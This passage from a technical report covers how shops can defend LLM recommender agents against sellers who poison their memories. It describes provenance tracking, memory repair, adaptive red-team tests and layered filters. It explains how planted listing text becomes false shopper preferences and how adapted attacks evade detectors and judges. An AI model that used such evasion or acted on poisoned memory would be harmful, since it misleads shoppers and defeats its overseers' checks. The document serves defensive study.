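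Another option is to start from a plan made with no memories and add each one alone. In the example, A and B each move the recommendation to the seller's kettle, so this test exposes both. It would work just as well against five redundant notes. But it misses notes that have an effect only in combination, such as "avoids noisy appliances" together with "this kettle is the quietest on sale". Removing either one changes the result, so single removals catch that pair. Running both tests on five memories takes eleven extra plans, or about 14 seconds in sequence. Neither test shows which influential notes are false, and the shopper may well have written the one about noisy appliances.

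Removing all the notes from one source at once would take fewer reruns than removing them one by one. If A and B both trace back to the same seller, a single rerun without them shows what that seller has gained, and five notes from three sources need only three reruns. The agent can group notes this way only if each note's source is still recorded after reflection has rewritten the note in the shopper's voice.

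## Recording where memories came from and undoing damage

A provenance record lets a shop trace a memory back to its source text, even after reflection has turned a seller's claim into what looks like the shopper's own preference. The record also shows which other memories were derived from that text, so the shop can repair them too.

### What a record has to hold

If a shopper's agent has stored the note "Dislikes loud appliances and values silence above price", the shop needs to know five things about the note.

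| Field | For this note | What the shop can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The tenth kettle's listing and a return form | Find every memory that drew on the listing |
| Time | 3 March, 19:42 | Tell whether the note came before or after an edit to the listing |
| Writer | The shopper's agent | Reject notes from unknown writers |
| Parent entries | The claim in the listing and the record of the return | Follow influence backwards and forwards |
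| Transformation | Reflection after a purchase | Repeat that step without the bad parent |

A record that named only the writer would make this note look safe, although the seller supplied half of its content.

The shop's software has to fill in these fields based on how the text arrived, because a seller can type "confirmed by the user" into a listing. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system in which a writer can lower the trust level of its own entry but never raise it.

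### How summaries lose their sources

In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a web page containing an instruction to resume a numbered workflow for future monitor set-ups. The agent's summary records this as the user's own workflow. The summary doesn't mention the web page, and nothing in it looks like an attack.

On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, at least 95.8% of the summaries presented outside text as the user's history or as something equally authoritative. With one small model, 99% of summaries did this, although only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action. The mislabelling rate matters more to a shop, because a false preference can change a ranking without the agent doing anything unusual.

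A filter that looked for a memory's source after summarization left the attack success rate unchanged. Asking the model to mention sources in its notes also failed, with 97% to 100% of attacks still succeeding in two synthetic tests. Xu and colleagues stopped every attack by storing the source outside the text and having ordinary code check it before any risky action.

That result depends on accurate records. Forging 10% of the user confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through. Removing 20% of the provenance data let no attacks through, but it lowered the success rate for legitimate actions to 81.4%.

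An agent with no long-term memory can also lose track of where its information came from. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes how coding agents summarise their own sessions when these grow too long. The summariser has to process everything in the session, so there is no separate storage decision to attach a check to.

### How MemLineage passes distrust on

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, attach a record to every memory and use it to limit what the agent may do:

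1. When the agent saves a note, the system records the writer, the time, the parent entries, and digital fingerprints of the source data and the prompt. It signs the record with the writer's private key, so any later change breaks the signature.
2. It adds a fingerprint of the signed entry to a Merkle log, a tree of fingerprints in which a change to any old entry would change the root. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original fingerprint in place.
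3. It links the new note to each entry the model was reading at the time. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly the entry shaped the note.
4. It uses the links to calculate how far to distrust the note.
5. When the agent recalls the note, the system checks the signature and the log, then attaches the distrust level.
6. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, ordinary code checks whether the memories behind it descend from outside text. If they do, the code can refuse, ask the user, or substitute a value from a trusted source.

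Distrust runs from 0 for trusted entries to 3 for outside text, with 1 and 2 for entries derived from trusted and untrusted parents. The rule for passing it on is:

distrust of a note = highest distrust among the parents whose weight is above τ

The table applies this rule to a shopper's memory with six entries and τ = 0.3.

| Entry | Text | Where it came from (weight) | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
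| 1 | "Wants to spend under £50" | The shopper typed it | 0 |
| 2 | "Returned a hair dryer as too loud" | Return form | 0 |
| 3 | "People in small flats value silence above everything" | The seller's listing | 3 |
| 4 | "Dislikes loud appliances and values silence above price" | Entry 2 (0.6), entry 3 (0.8) | 3 |
| 5 | "Pay extra for a quiet fan" | Entry 4 (0.9) | 3 |
| 6 | "Show cheaper appliances first" | Entry 1 (0.9) | 0 |

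Entry 4 has one legitimate parent and one planted parent, and it takes the planted parent's level. Entry 5 inherits that level even though it didn't draw on the listing directly. Distrust doesn't weaken from one entry to the next, because each link passes on either the full level or nothing.

Ouyang and Hou tested three attacks, all of which succeeded when there was no defence. Signatures and the log stopped only the attack that wrote entries under an unregistered key, while the full system stopped all three. These tests used fixed scripts in place of a live model, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail. In a small live test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Saving a note took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight recalled notes took 0.7 milliseconds.

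A recommender would get less protection than these results suggest. MemLineage blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, but deliberately lets the agent use untrusted memories to answer questions, and a ranking is more like an answer than a payment. Entry 4 would keep its warning label but still raise the quiet kettle's ranking. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* also does not try to prevent biased answers, and found that they remained common under every defence it tested. A shop would need its own rule, such as one that prevents memories derived from a seller's text from raising that seller's products in the ranking. No published test of such a rule seems to exist.

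### When the estimated influence is wrong

MemLineage depends entirely on the weights, which are estimates. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to every entry the model was reading. This misses none of those entries, but an agent that reads ten listings before writing a note would mark almost every note as seller-derived. A second language model can judge each parent's influence instead, but this requires an extra model call for each note.

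A judge can lose track over several rewrites. Ouyang and Hou simulated one whose weights start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step:

0.90 → 0.63 → 0.44 → 0.31 → 0.22

With a threshold of τ = 0.3, a note stays marked as untrusted through four rewrites but loses that mark at the fifth. It then has no parent above the threshold, so MemLineage treats it as fully trusted by default. MemLineage recommends a threshold of 0.10 for chains of five steps, but a recommender that reflects after every purchase could easily produce longer chains.

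The same error can occur in a single step. If the judge gave the link from entry 3 to entry 4 a weight of 0.2, entries 4 and 5 would both drop to level 0. A shop could distrust every note without a strong parent, but this would also block a reminder the shopper typed directly, unless the system recorded the shopper's confirmation.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested a gate modelled on MemLineage, using an LLM judge to identify what each note was derived from. Attacks that disguised their origin succeeded 47% of the time. In a smaller test on three models, distrusting notes of unclear origin cut the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries from 78% to 0%, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

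That stricter setting had no effect on attacks that sent false data through a trusted tool, which still succeeded 74% of the time. A shop has this problem if sellers enter the noise levels in its product database. The agent reads "38 decibels" from the shop's own database, and the seller no longer appears as the source. To fix this, the database should pass on the seller's label with the figure.

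### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, an older approach from computer security, labels each piece of data and combines the labels whenever a program combines the data. CaMeL does this for the values in a single request. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that Fides, a similar system for agents, loses its labels when the session ends. If the agent stores the kettle claim on Monday and uses it on Thursday, Fides cannot connect the two events.

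Labels also tend to spread until they are useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and suggests fuzzy labels that measure how much of the original information each output carries. MemLineage's weights do something similar. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory separately, because one combined label for a whole session would make most of the memory unusable.

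*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attacks through a trusted intermediary always succeeded when the data took on the intermediary's trust level, and never succeeded when it kept the trust level of its original source. But limiting data to its original trust level also blocked correct information from low-trust sources, such as a first-time reviewer who rightly reports that a kettle is loud.

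NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, traces outside text through the logs after a session instead of labelling it during the session. It first looks for outside text that reappears in other words. If it finds no match, it tests whether the agent would have taken the same action without the outside text. On 400 scenarios that the team wrote, it found 93.5% of the real flows from outside text to actions, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. The score combining these two measures was 0.928, against 0.522 for Fides. The audit added about a quarter of a second per logged execution, but because it runs afterwards, it cannot stop the first bad recommendation.

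### Tracing a bad recommendation to its text

Some shops will discover an attack before they have kept any records. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built for question answering, starts from a user's complaint:

1. It takes the user's question and the wrong answer, and retrieves the five texts that best match the question.
2. A language model reads each text and decides whether it pushes the reader towards that wrong answer.
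3. The system removes the texts that do, retrieves more and repeats the check until it has five harmless ones.
4. It asks the original question again. If the answer is still wrong, the mistake probably came from the model.

Across three attacks and three sets of questions, the system missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a later system, RAGOrigin, which narrows the search to a few dozen texts, scores how responsible each one is for the error, and adjusts the threshold for each case.

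RAGForensics would be harder to use for recommendations. It needs a user who knows the answer is wrong, and a shopper who sees a mediocre kettle in second place has little reason to complain. It also instructs its language model to ignore whether a text is true. Few honest texts support a false answer to a factual question, but many honest reviews recommend a particular kettle, and the system could flag them all.

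Investigators who don't check an agent's memory can misidentify the cause of a failure. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) examined 64 failures caused by poisoned memory, and a method that used only session logs attributed all of them to the model. A shop that relied on that diagnosis would retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place. Restarting the agent doesn't fix the problem either, since Singh and Singhal (2026) found that the unwanted behaviour stopped only after they purged the memory.

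### Repairing the six-entry memory

With complete records, a shop could repair the shopper's memory as follows:

1. Freeze writes, so that the agent cannot copy the planted claim into new notes during the repair.
2. Find the source entry. The shopper asks why the shop keeps suggesting expensive fans. That leads to entry 5, then back through entry 4 to entry 3.
3. Follow the descendants of entry 3, which are entries 4 and 5, and take all three out of use.
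4. Delete entry 3, then delete or recompute entries 4 and 5.
5. Rerun the recommendations that used any of the three, including saved shortlists and emails waiting to go out.
6. Check for residue by repeating the original request in a new session and searching for notes that resemble the planted claim but have no recorded link to it.

Step 3 can involve many shoppers' accounts. In AgentCF, an item's memory influences the memories of the users who encounter it, so the shop has to follow links from the kettle's memory to theirs.

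Entry 4 is the hard case, because half of it is true. The shop has three options in step 4.

| Choice | Entry 4 becomes | Entry 5 becomes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep notes with any honest ancestor | Unchanged | Unchanged | The planted preference survives |
| Delete every descendant | Nothing | Nothing | The agent loses what it had correctly learned about noise |
| Recompute from honest parents | "Dislikes loud appliances" | "Check how loud a fan is" | The shop needs entry 2 and two more model calls |

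Recomputing gives the best result, but only if the agent kept entry 2 after summarising it. If the agent had deleted entry 2 to save space, the shop would have to either lose good memory or keep bad memory.

Xu and colleagues' system partly solves this problem by tracking sources for each claim within a note. It could keep "dislikes loud appliances", which is based on the return form, and restrict "values silence above price". When the system can't determine which source supports a claim, it defaults to the least trusted one.

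### How well repairs work

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone deletes or corrects a memory, or changes a tool that it depends on. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries in use. MemoRepair left none, because it withdraws every entry derived from the changed item before rebuilding. Skipping the withdrawal roughly halved the repair time but kept all the affected entries in use until the repair ended.

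MemoRepair left much of the withdrawn memory unrestored. After a deletion, it restored 22.4% of the entries it considered for repair in a test of tool use and 5.1% in a test of long-term memory, where most entries depended on the deleted parent. After a correction, which supplies a replacement, it restored 45.1% and 33.1%, respectively.

One missing link in the records can hide everything derived through it, so even small gaps left many affected entries in use. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

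In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) repaired 150 failed tasks, 48 of them in shopping. Their method starts from memories that someone has already identified as faulty and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. The table compares this method with other repairs. Recurrence is the share of repaired cases that failed again when the researchers repeated the request with the repaired memory.

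| Repair | Answers corrected | Recurrence | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Delete only the memories the agent had recalled | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Let an LLM judge plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, rerun every step that can be repeated | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

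Rerunning selected steps corrects the most answers, but more than a quarter of the corrected answers fail again. Outdated memories had the highest recurrence rate, at 78.1%. In a separate test with 50 cases of planted memories, the method corrected 68.0% of the answers, and 5.9% of those failed again.

Their method keeps any derived memory that it can trace to at least one honest source, as in the first choice for entry 4. Of 143 derived memories in the main test, 141 passed this check. The check doesn't test whether the honest source supports the whole note, so a shop facing a deliberate attacker should probably recompute mixed notes instead.

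*memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean a poisoned memory. Deleting entries by their recorded source did best, with a recovery score of 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. But when a trusted source's note contained both a true fact and a planted instruction, every automatic method that left the rest of the memory intact failed, and *memorywire* sends those notes to a person.

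Deleting the original record is even less useful once an agent has turned it into a routine. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through learned skills continued after the researchers deleted the poisoned records. The check for residue must therefore cover saved search filters and shopping routines as well as notes. *MemoryDojo* (2026) suggests a useful distinction for that check between planted entries that were never removed and new entries copied from them. Surviving originals mean the deletion missed something, while new copies suggest the agent kept writing from bad memories.

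Repairing the agent's memory cannot reverse a purchase. If the planted note led a shopper to buy the kettle, the order is real and accurately recorded, and the agent may treat it in a later reflection as evidence that the shopper likes quiet appliances. The shop should mark such orders so that the agent does not learn from them.

### Perfect records of false claims

The seller's claim that the kettle runs at 38 decibels can have a flawless record even though the kettle runs at 54. The record lists the correct source and time, the signature is valid, and nobody has altered the entry. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that a tamper-evident format can reveal that an entry has changed but not that it is harmful. The provenance baseline in the CognitiveGuard study failed for this reason.

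A provenance record lets a shop decide what a memory may influence, identify the account that supplied it, and find everything derived from it. The record does not show who was using that account or whether the memory is accurate, so the shop still has to check its content.

### Storage and privacy

In MemLineage's format, a record with five parents takes about 300 bytes: 64 for the signature, 32 for each of the two fingerprints, about 40 for the identifiers and time, and roughly 24 for each parent. Records for 100 million notes would therefore take about 30 gigabytes. Keeping the original texts and earlier versions takes far more space, but the shop cannot recompute anything without them. Recomputing can also be slow. *MemTrace* (2026) warns that repairing an early memory may mean replaying hundreds of later interactions.

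Provenance also creates a privacy problem, because it preserves history a shopper may want to erase. MemLineage's log keeps a fingerprint of every deleted entry and a marker giving the reason for the deletion. The fingerprint does not contain the text, so the shop can erase the entry, but the log still shows that it existed. Links between accounts are more revealing, since they can show that one person's purchase shaped another person's recommendations.

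When a shopper asks the shop to forget a nickel allergy, the shop needs to find every summary and filter that drew on the allergy note, just as it would for a poisoned entry. It finds them through the recorded links between entries, so it should erase the note and repair those summaries and filters before it deletes the links. After that, the shop can no longer trace that part of the memory if someone later reports an attack.

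## Testing the defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the success rates given so far come from tests in which the attacker did not know about the defence. Defences usually do worse when the attacker can adapt to them. CognitiveGuard's failure rate, for example, roughly tripled when the attacker knew its full design.

### How twelve published defences held up

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to make a model break its own rules). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

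A shop might use some of the twelve defences to keep instructions apart from item text. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For Meta-SecAlign, the share let through rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not catch them without flagging many more honest texts. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

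Keeping a defence's design secret helped only a little. The defence MELON runs each task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. It failed 76% of the time against an attack that didn't take its design into account, and 95% of the time against one that did. People also found weaknesses that automated search missed, collectively succeeding every time on a subset of the tests where automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

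These figures are closer to a worst case than to what a shop should expect. The attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking the detectors could see the detector's confidence score, which a shop would not show to sellers. Some later training methods, such as SecPO, have also held up better against persistent attackers. But the attackers in the agent tests had to make an agent take an unauthorised action, while a seller only has to move a kettle up a few places in the ranking, which may take much milder text.

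### A test procedure for a shop

A shop can run its own adaptive test on a copy of the recommender, with staff or a language model writing as the seller:

1. Freeze the defence. Fix the models, prompts and thresholds before the attack starts, and log the model version on every call. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that one provider had served a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches.
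2. Write down what the attacker knows and can spend. The attacker might see only the ranking, or also see which texts the filter flags, or know the whole design. The budget should cover edits, accounts and test requests.
3. Let the attacker pursue rank and evasion together. Each attempt scores the number of places gained, or zero if the defence flags the text.
4. Run the final texts on new requests, with and without the defence, in several random orders of the candidate items.
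5. Count how many of the attacks that worked without the defence still work with it, and how many work only with it.
6. Run ordinary requests with no attack, and report the hit rate, NDCG, false positive rate and displacement of honest items.

Step 5 needs both counts. Suppose the attacker produces 200 texts, and 100 of them reach the top three without the defence. With the defence, 30 of those 100 still reach the top three, and so do six of the others. The defence has blocked 70% of the attacks that worked without it. Reporting only that 36 of 200 attacks succeeded would credit the defence with stopping 94 texts that never worked. The six also need to be reported, because the defence caused that harm.

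Text edited to pass a filter may match the request less well, so the search may never retrieve it. *GuardRAG* (2026) checks for this in its adaptive tests by counting how often at least three poisoned documents reach the ten candidates. It also reports the share of poisoned documents removed and the share of honest documents removed by mistake.

For step 6, everything except the defence has to stay the same. *The Price of Safety* (2026) does this for memory defences by keeping the same model, questions and judge throughout. In its first test of four stacked defences, one defence lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, but a silent failure could have looked like a real result.

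Small samples can also mislead. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-question pilot in which attack success rates ranged from 40% to 70% on identical inputs. With 100 questions, the rate varied by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Some tests described as adaptive are too weak to count as adaptive. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its defence remained highly effective against two adaptive attacks, one in which GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned texts and one in which people rewrote them by hand. Paraphrasing changes the wording but involves no search for texts the filter misses, so these results are weak evidence of how the defence would fare against an attacker who keeps trying.

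Tests should also vary the attack. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which each planted text comes from one of three attack methods, chosen at random. The texts then have less in common, so it is harder for a filter that looks for clusters of similar passages to remove them all.

### Three layers that failed together

The TriShieldRAG study followed several of these steps and reported a result unfavourable to its own design. The defence has three layers. The first screens each document for suspicious wording, the second ranks the remaining documents by trust, and the third compares answers from three language models made by different companies. If the answers conflict, the system drops the least trusted document and retrieves again.

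Mohanty and colleagues tested it with five planted documents for each of 100 questions. The adaptive attacker used the same false passages as the ordinary one and changed only their formatting.

| Questions | Attacker | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Did not adapt | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Did not adapt | 89% | 10% |
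| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

Nearly all the original protection came from one signal in the first layer. That signal scored every planted document at exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking it. The formatting change reduced the signal to zero, and all 500 documents in the Natural Questions test got through. The researchers had set their program to stop unless every document passed the first layer, so they knew they were measuring a real evasion.

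The other two layers then made matters slightly worse on Natural Questions. When planted documents dominated the retrieved set, the second layer rated them as more trustworthy than the genuine ones. When there was a disagreement in the third layer, the system therefore discarded genuine documents, and the models voted on what was left. Using models from different companies gave little independence because all three read the same documents. Their agreement peaked at 0.96, when the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Even with no planted documents, the third layer discarded a genuine document in 11 of 100 questions.

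The reformatted documents were less effective against the undefended system, with success falling from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, though only from 89% to 86% on HotpotQA. A filter can thus weaken an attack by forcing the attacker to adapt, even when it catches none of the adapted documents. A shop will see this benefit only if it also tests those documents with the defence turned off.

### Virus Cascade and four defences

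An agentic recommender needs a longer test, because planted text can spread through memory after the attacker has stopped. To measure this, Hao and colleagues gave one invented user a memory containing four unusual phrases and included that user in one round of AgentCF. They then removed the user and ran four more rounds with 100 ordinary users.

By the fifth round, 38% of ordinary users had picked up at least one phrase in their memories. Once a user's memory contained a phrase, it still contained one 78.0% to 81.7% of the time in later rounds, compared with a 2% baseline in a run without the invented user. The estimate for the last interval is weak because it rests on an average of only two users. AgentCF rewrites the memory in each round, so a phrase remained only if reflection restated it.

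The researchers placed those phrases in memory themselves, which a real seller could not do. Their actual attack, Virus Cascade, uses only an edited product description and ordinary purchases from accounts numbering 5% of the honest users. The table shows the attacked item's exposure rate on a catalogue of CDs and vinyl, averaged over three recommenders that each ranked 100 candidates. It also includes DrunkAgent, the earlier memory attack, for comparison.

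| Defence | What it examines | Virus Cascade E@20 | DrunkAgent E@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.461 | 0.140 |
| Fraudar | Suspicious groups of accounts | 0.320 | 0.068 |
| A-MemGuard | Disagreement between memories | 0.225 | 0.027 |
| ONION | Out-of-place words | 0.220 | 0.033 |
| TrustRAG | Near-copies and conflicts with the model's own knowledge | 0.138 | 0.064 |

Hao and colleagues compare attacks only within each defence, because every defence changes how the recommender works, so the table is not a reliable ranking of defences. With no attack, H@20 (the hit rate for the top 20) averaged 0.26 without a defence, 0.33 with Fraudar, 0.38 with TrustRAG and 0.43 with A-MemGuard. Part of the difference in exposure may therefore come from the altered pipeline rather than from catching the attack. The study also does not report the item's exposure rate without an attack, so it is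 unclear how much of the remaining 0.138 under TrustRAG the attack caused.

The researchers also didn't tune Virus Cascade to any of the four defences, so the test was not fully adaptive. An attacker who knew that the shop used TrustRAG could probably do better than 0.138.

Other results from the same study suggest where a shop could intervene. The attack needs both the edited description and the planned purchases. Average exposure fell to 0.081 with the original description and to 0.158 with random purchases, both in the same range as TrustRAG's figures. Having fewer fake accounts per user also helps the shop. Average exposure was 0.124 when five accounts had to influence 500 users instead of 100.

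A shop could also stop updating item memories and update only shoppers' memories. This cut exposure from 0.461 to 0.212 on CDs and vinyl, but only from 0.307 to 0.290 on films and television.

### What filters leave behind

A filter can have a good detection rate and still let most of the harm through. *GEO-Bench* shows this by measuring how much rank gain remains after filtering. A rank gain of 1 means an item moved from last place to first, and 0 means it did not move. The benchmark tested 15 methods of rewriting or extending product descriptions on 729 items, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main ranking model. When a filter flagged an edit, the researchers restored the original text, so that edit gained nothing.

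The test compared an LLM judge with a list of promotional keywords, both at a 6% false positive rate. The "either" column shows what remained after removing any text that at least one of them flagged.

| Type of edit | Rank gain | Judge flags | Gain left after judge | After keywords | After either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with feedback, smaller writing model | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
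| Repeated attempts with feedback, larger writing model | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Combined improvements to the text | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Garbled text (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

The judge caught all of the garbled text, but that text barely worked as an attack. It did much worse on the combined improvements than the 31% implies, because most of the edits it flagged had not raised the item's rank. It missed more than 90% of the edits in that style that took an item to first place. This is the main reason to count only attacks that worked without the defence.

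A common measure of detector quality, which averages over every possible threshold, would have hidden the problem. By that measure, the judge told the combined improvements from original text 91% of the time when shown one of each. But a shop has to pick one threshold, and that threshold may not carry over to another catalogue. A threshold set to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four collections flagged 43% of them in a fifth.

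The measured strength of an attack also depends on the evaluation script. The same StealthRank texts had an average gain of 0.25 under StealthRank's own script and 0.05 under the shared script in *GEO-Bench*, which used a different prompt format and ten random item orders. A shop should therefore use one script for all its tests and not compare its results with figures from other papers.

None of the attackers had tuned their text against the judge. The strongest method did use feedback from the ranking, which helped more than access to the model's internals. A single attempt by the same writing model, without feedback, gained only 0.053. If an attacker could also see which texts the judge flagged, the gain left after filtering would probably be higher than the table shows.

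### Does evasion make the text harmless?

In the best case, a filter blocks every kind of manipulation, so an attacker can pass it only by writing a clear and useful description, which helps the shopper.

The best evidence for this view comes from *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025), which gave five language models shopping requests, each with ten Amazon listings. The ranking prompt told the models to rank manipulative descriptions lower and to flag any that looked questionable. An automated attacker then spent six rounds revising its instructions for rewriting listings, aiming for a high rank and few flags. It started from four sets of instructions, three of them manipulative.

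Across the 20 combinations of starting point and ranking model, the share of listings flagged fell by an average of 60 percentage points, and the average rank improved by 2.2 places. One starting point called for extreme superlatives, and at first every model flagged every listing it produced. On GPT-5, the product initially lost 4.14 places. By the end, no model flagged more than 8% of these listings, and the product gained 0.52 places on GPT-5. All three manipulative starting points had shifted towards careful, factual prose, with instructions such as keeping a "neutral and trustworthy tone". Bagga and colleagues conclude that the gains came from better content rather than manipulation.

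Much of the 2.2-place improvement was the attacker recovering from penalties. The final gain was about half a place, close to the average gain of 0.56 places when the researchers asked GPT-5 to improve listings for an AI ranker. In this test, the attacker therefore gained roughly what an honest seller could have gained through ordinary rewriting.

The argument holds only if text that passes the filter has to be both true and informative, and the experiment did not show that it has to be true. Three volunteers checked 100 rewritten listings against the originals and rated their faithfulness at 91.1 out of 100 on average, but those listings came from a separate run whose instructions required the writer to keep to the facts, not from the stealth attack. A listing can claim "38 decibels at full boil" in the same neutral and trustworthy tone as the true figure of 54. The attacker also wrote with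 GPT-4.1, which may be more reluctant to invent facts than a dishonest seller.

Other tests show that fluent falsehoods do pass. SCI-Defense missed most listings with inflated specifications, and in the SIREN study, invented review figures moved a tour operator to first place. The adapted documents in the TriShieldRAG test kept the same false statements and changed only their presentation to evade the filter.

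Even text that seems accurate can serve an attack. Twenty people read original descriptions alongside those written for Virus Cascade. They suspected manipulation in 21.9% of the attack descriptions and 19.3% of the originals. On a five-point scale for factual consistency, the attack descriptions averaged 4.16 and the originals 4.31, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet together with the fake accounts, the attack descriptions put the item in the top 20 for nearly half of users. If the descriptions were as accurate as they seemed, the harm came from the planned purchases and how reflection interpreted them, so checking the text alone would not have stopped it.

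Another gap is omission, because a product description can be true in every sentence and still leave out a fact that would put a shopper off, such as a lid that leaks.

A shop can test the optimistic view on its own defence by running the same attack twice. In one run, the attacker may use only true statements about the product, and in the other, the attacker may invent them. The difference in rank gain after filtering is what lying is worth:

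value of lying = gain with invented claims − gain with true claims only

If the truthful and dishonest sellers each gain half a place in the ranking, the filter has pushed the dishonest seller towards harmless text. If the truthful seller gains half a place and the dishonest one gains three, the filter has only led the dishonest seller to word its lies more calmly. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

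### How much a second layer adds

Because every filter misses something, the usual advice is to use several. Suppose one layer misses 10% of poisoned texts and another misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Suppose one layer of defence lets through 10% of poisoned texts and another lets through 20%. If the layers fail independently, 2% of the texts get past both. But if every text that gets past the better layer also gets past the other, the share is 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. The true figure usually lies in between.

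*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) discusses the same problem for the safety barriers around particle physics experiments. Let c be the share of cases in which a common cause defeats both layers, and let q₁ and q₂ be the layers' miss rates in all other cases. Then:

joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

The table keeps the overall miss rates at 10% and 20% and changes only the size of the shared blind spot.

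| Texts in the shared blind spot | Texts that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

If the detectors all miss the same one text in twenty, their joint miss rate nearly triples. False specifications stated plainly could easily make up that one in twenty, since neither a perplexity filter nor a judge of persuasive style is designed to catch them.

Yang measured how often different safety checks on AI agents' actions missed the same dangerous actions. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but the actual figure was 5.2%. Fixed rules missed 13.4% on their own, but only 1.3% of actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The rules matched patterns in the text and used no language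 model, which may be why their mistakes overlapped so little with the judge's. Some of the overlap between judges arose because certain cases were hard for all of them.

Yang converts these figures into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the two judges, this gives ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The rules and the judge come to about 2.1.

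A layer's accuracy when tested alone does not show how much it will add to the other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. In these joint figures, a case sent to a human reviewer counts as caught, and counting it as missed reversed five of the study's conclusions. A shop that sends doubtful listings to reviewers should count them as caught only if the reviewers have time to look.

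Adding layers increases false flags, because an honest listing has to pass every one. In *GEO-Bench*, the judge and the keyword list each flagged 6% of honest descriptions, and together they flagged 10%.

The agent study did not include an adaptive attacker, and Yang warns that a good score does not protect against someone who targets the cases that every layer misses. A shop can look for those cases by replaying attacks designed for one layer against the others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests jailbreak defences this way, running each one on prompts that attackers had tuned against the others. If text that gets past the persuasion judge also gets past the memory screen, the shop has found a weakness in both layers that a seller could exploit.

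Even independent layers mostly just delay a persistent seller. If each new attempt has a 2% chance of passing both layers, and the attempts are independent, the seller will more likely than not succeed at least once in 35 attempts. At 10%, it takes seven. A seller who learns from each failure would need fewer, so the protection also depends on how many edits the shop allows and how quickly the seller can see their effect.
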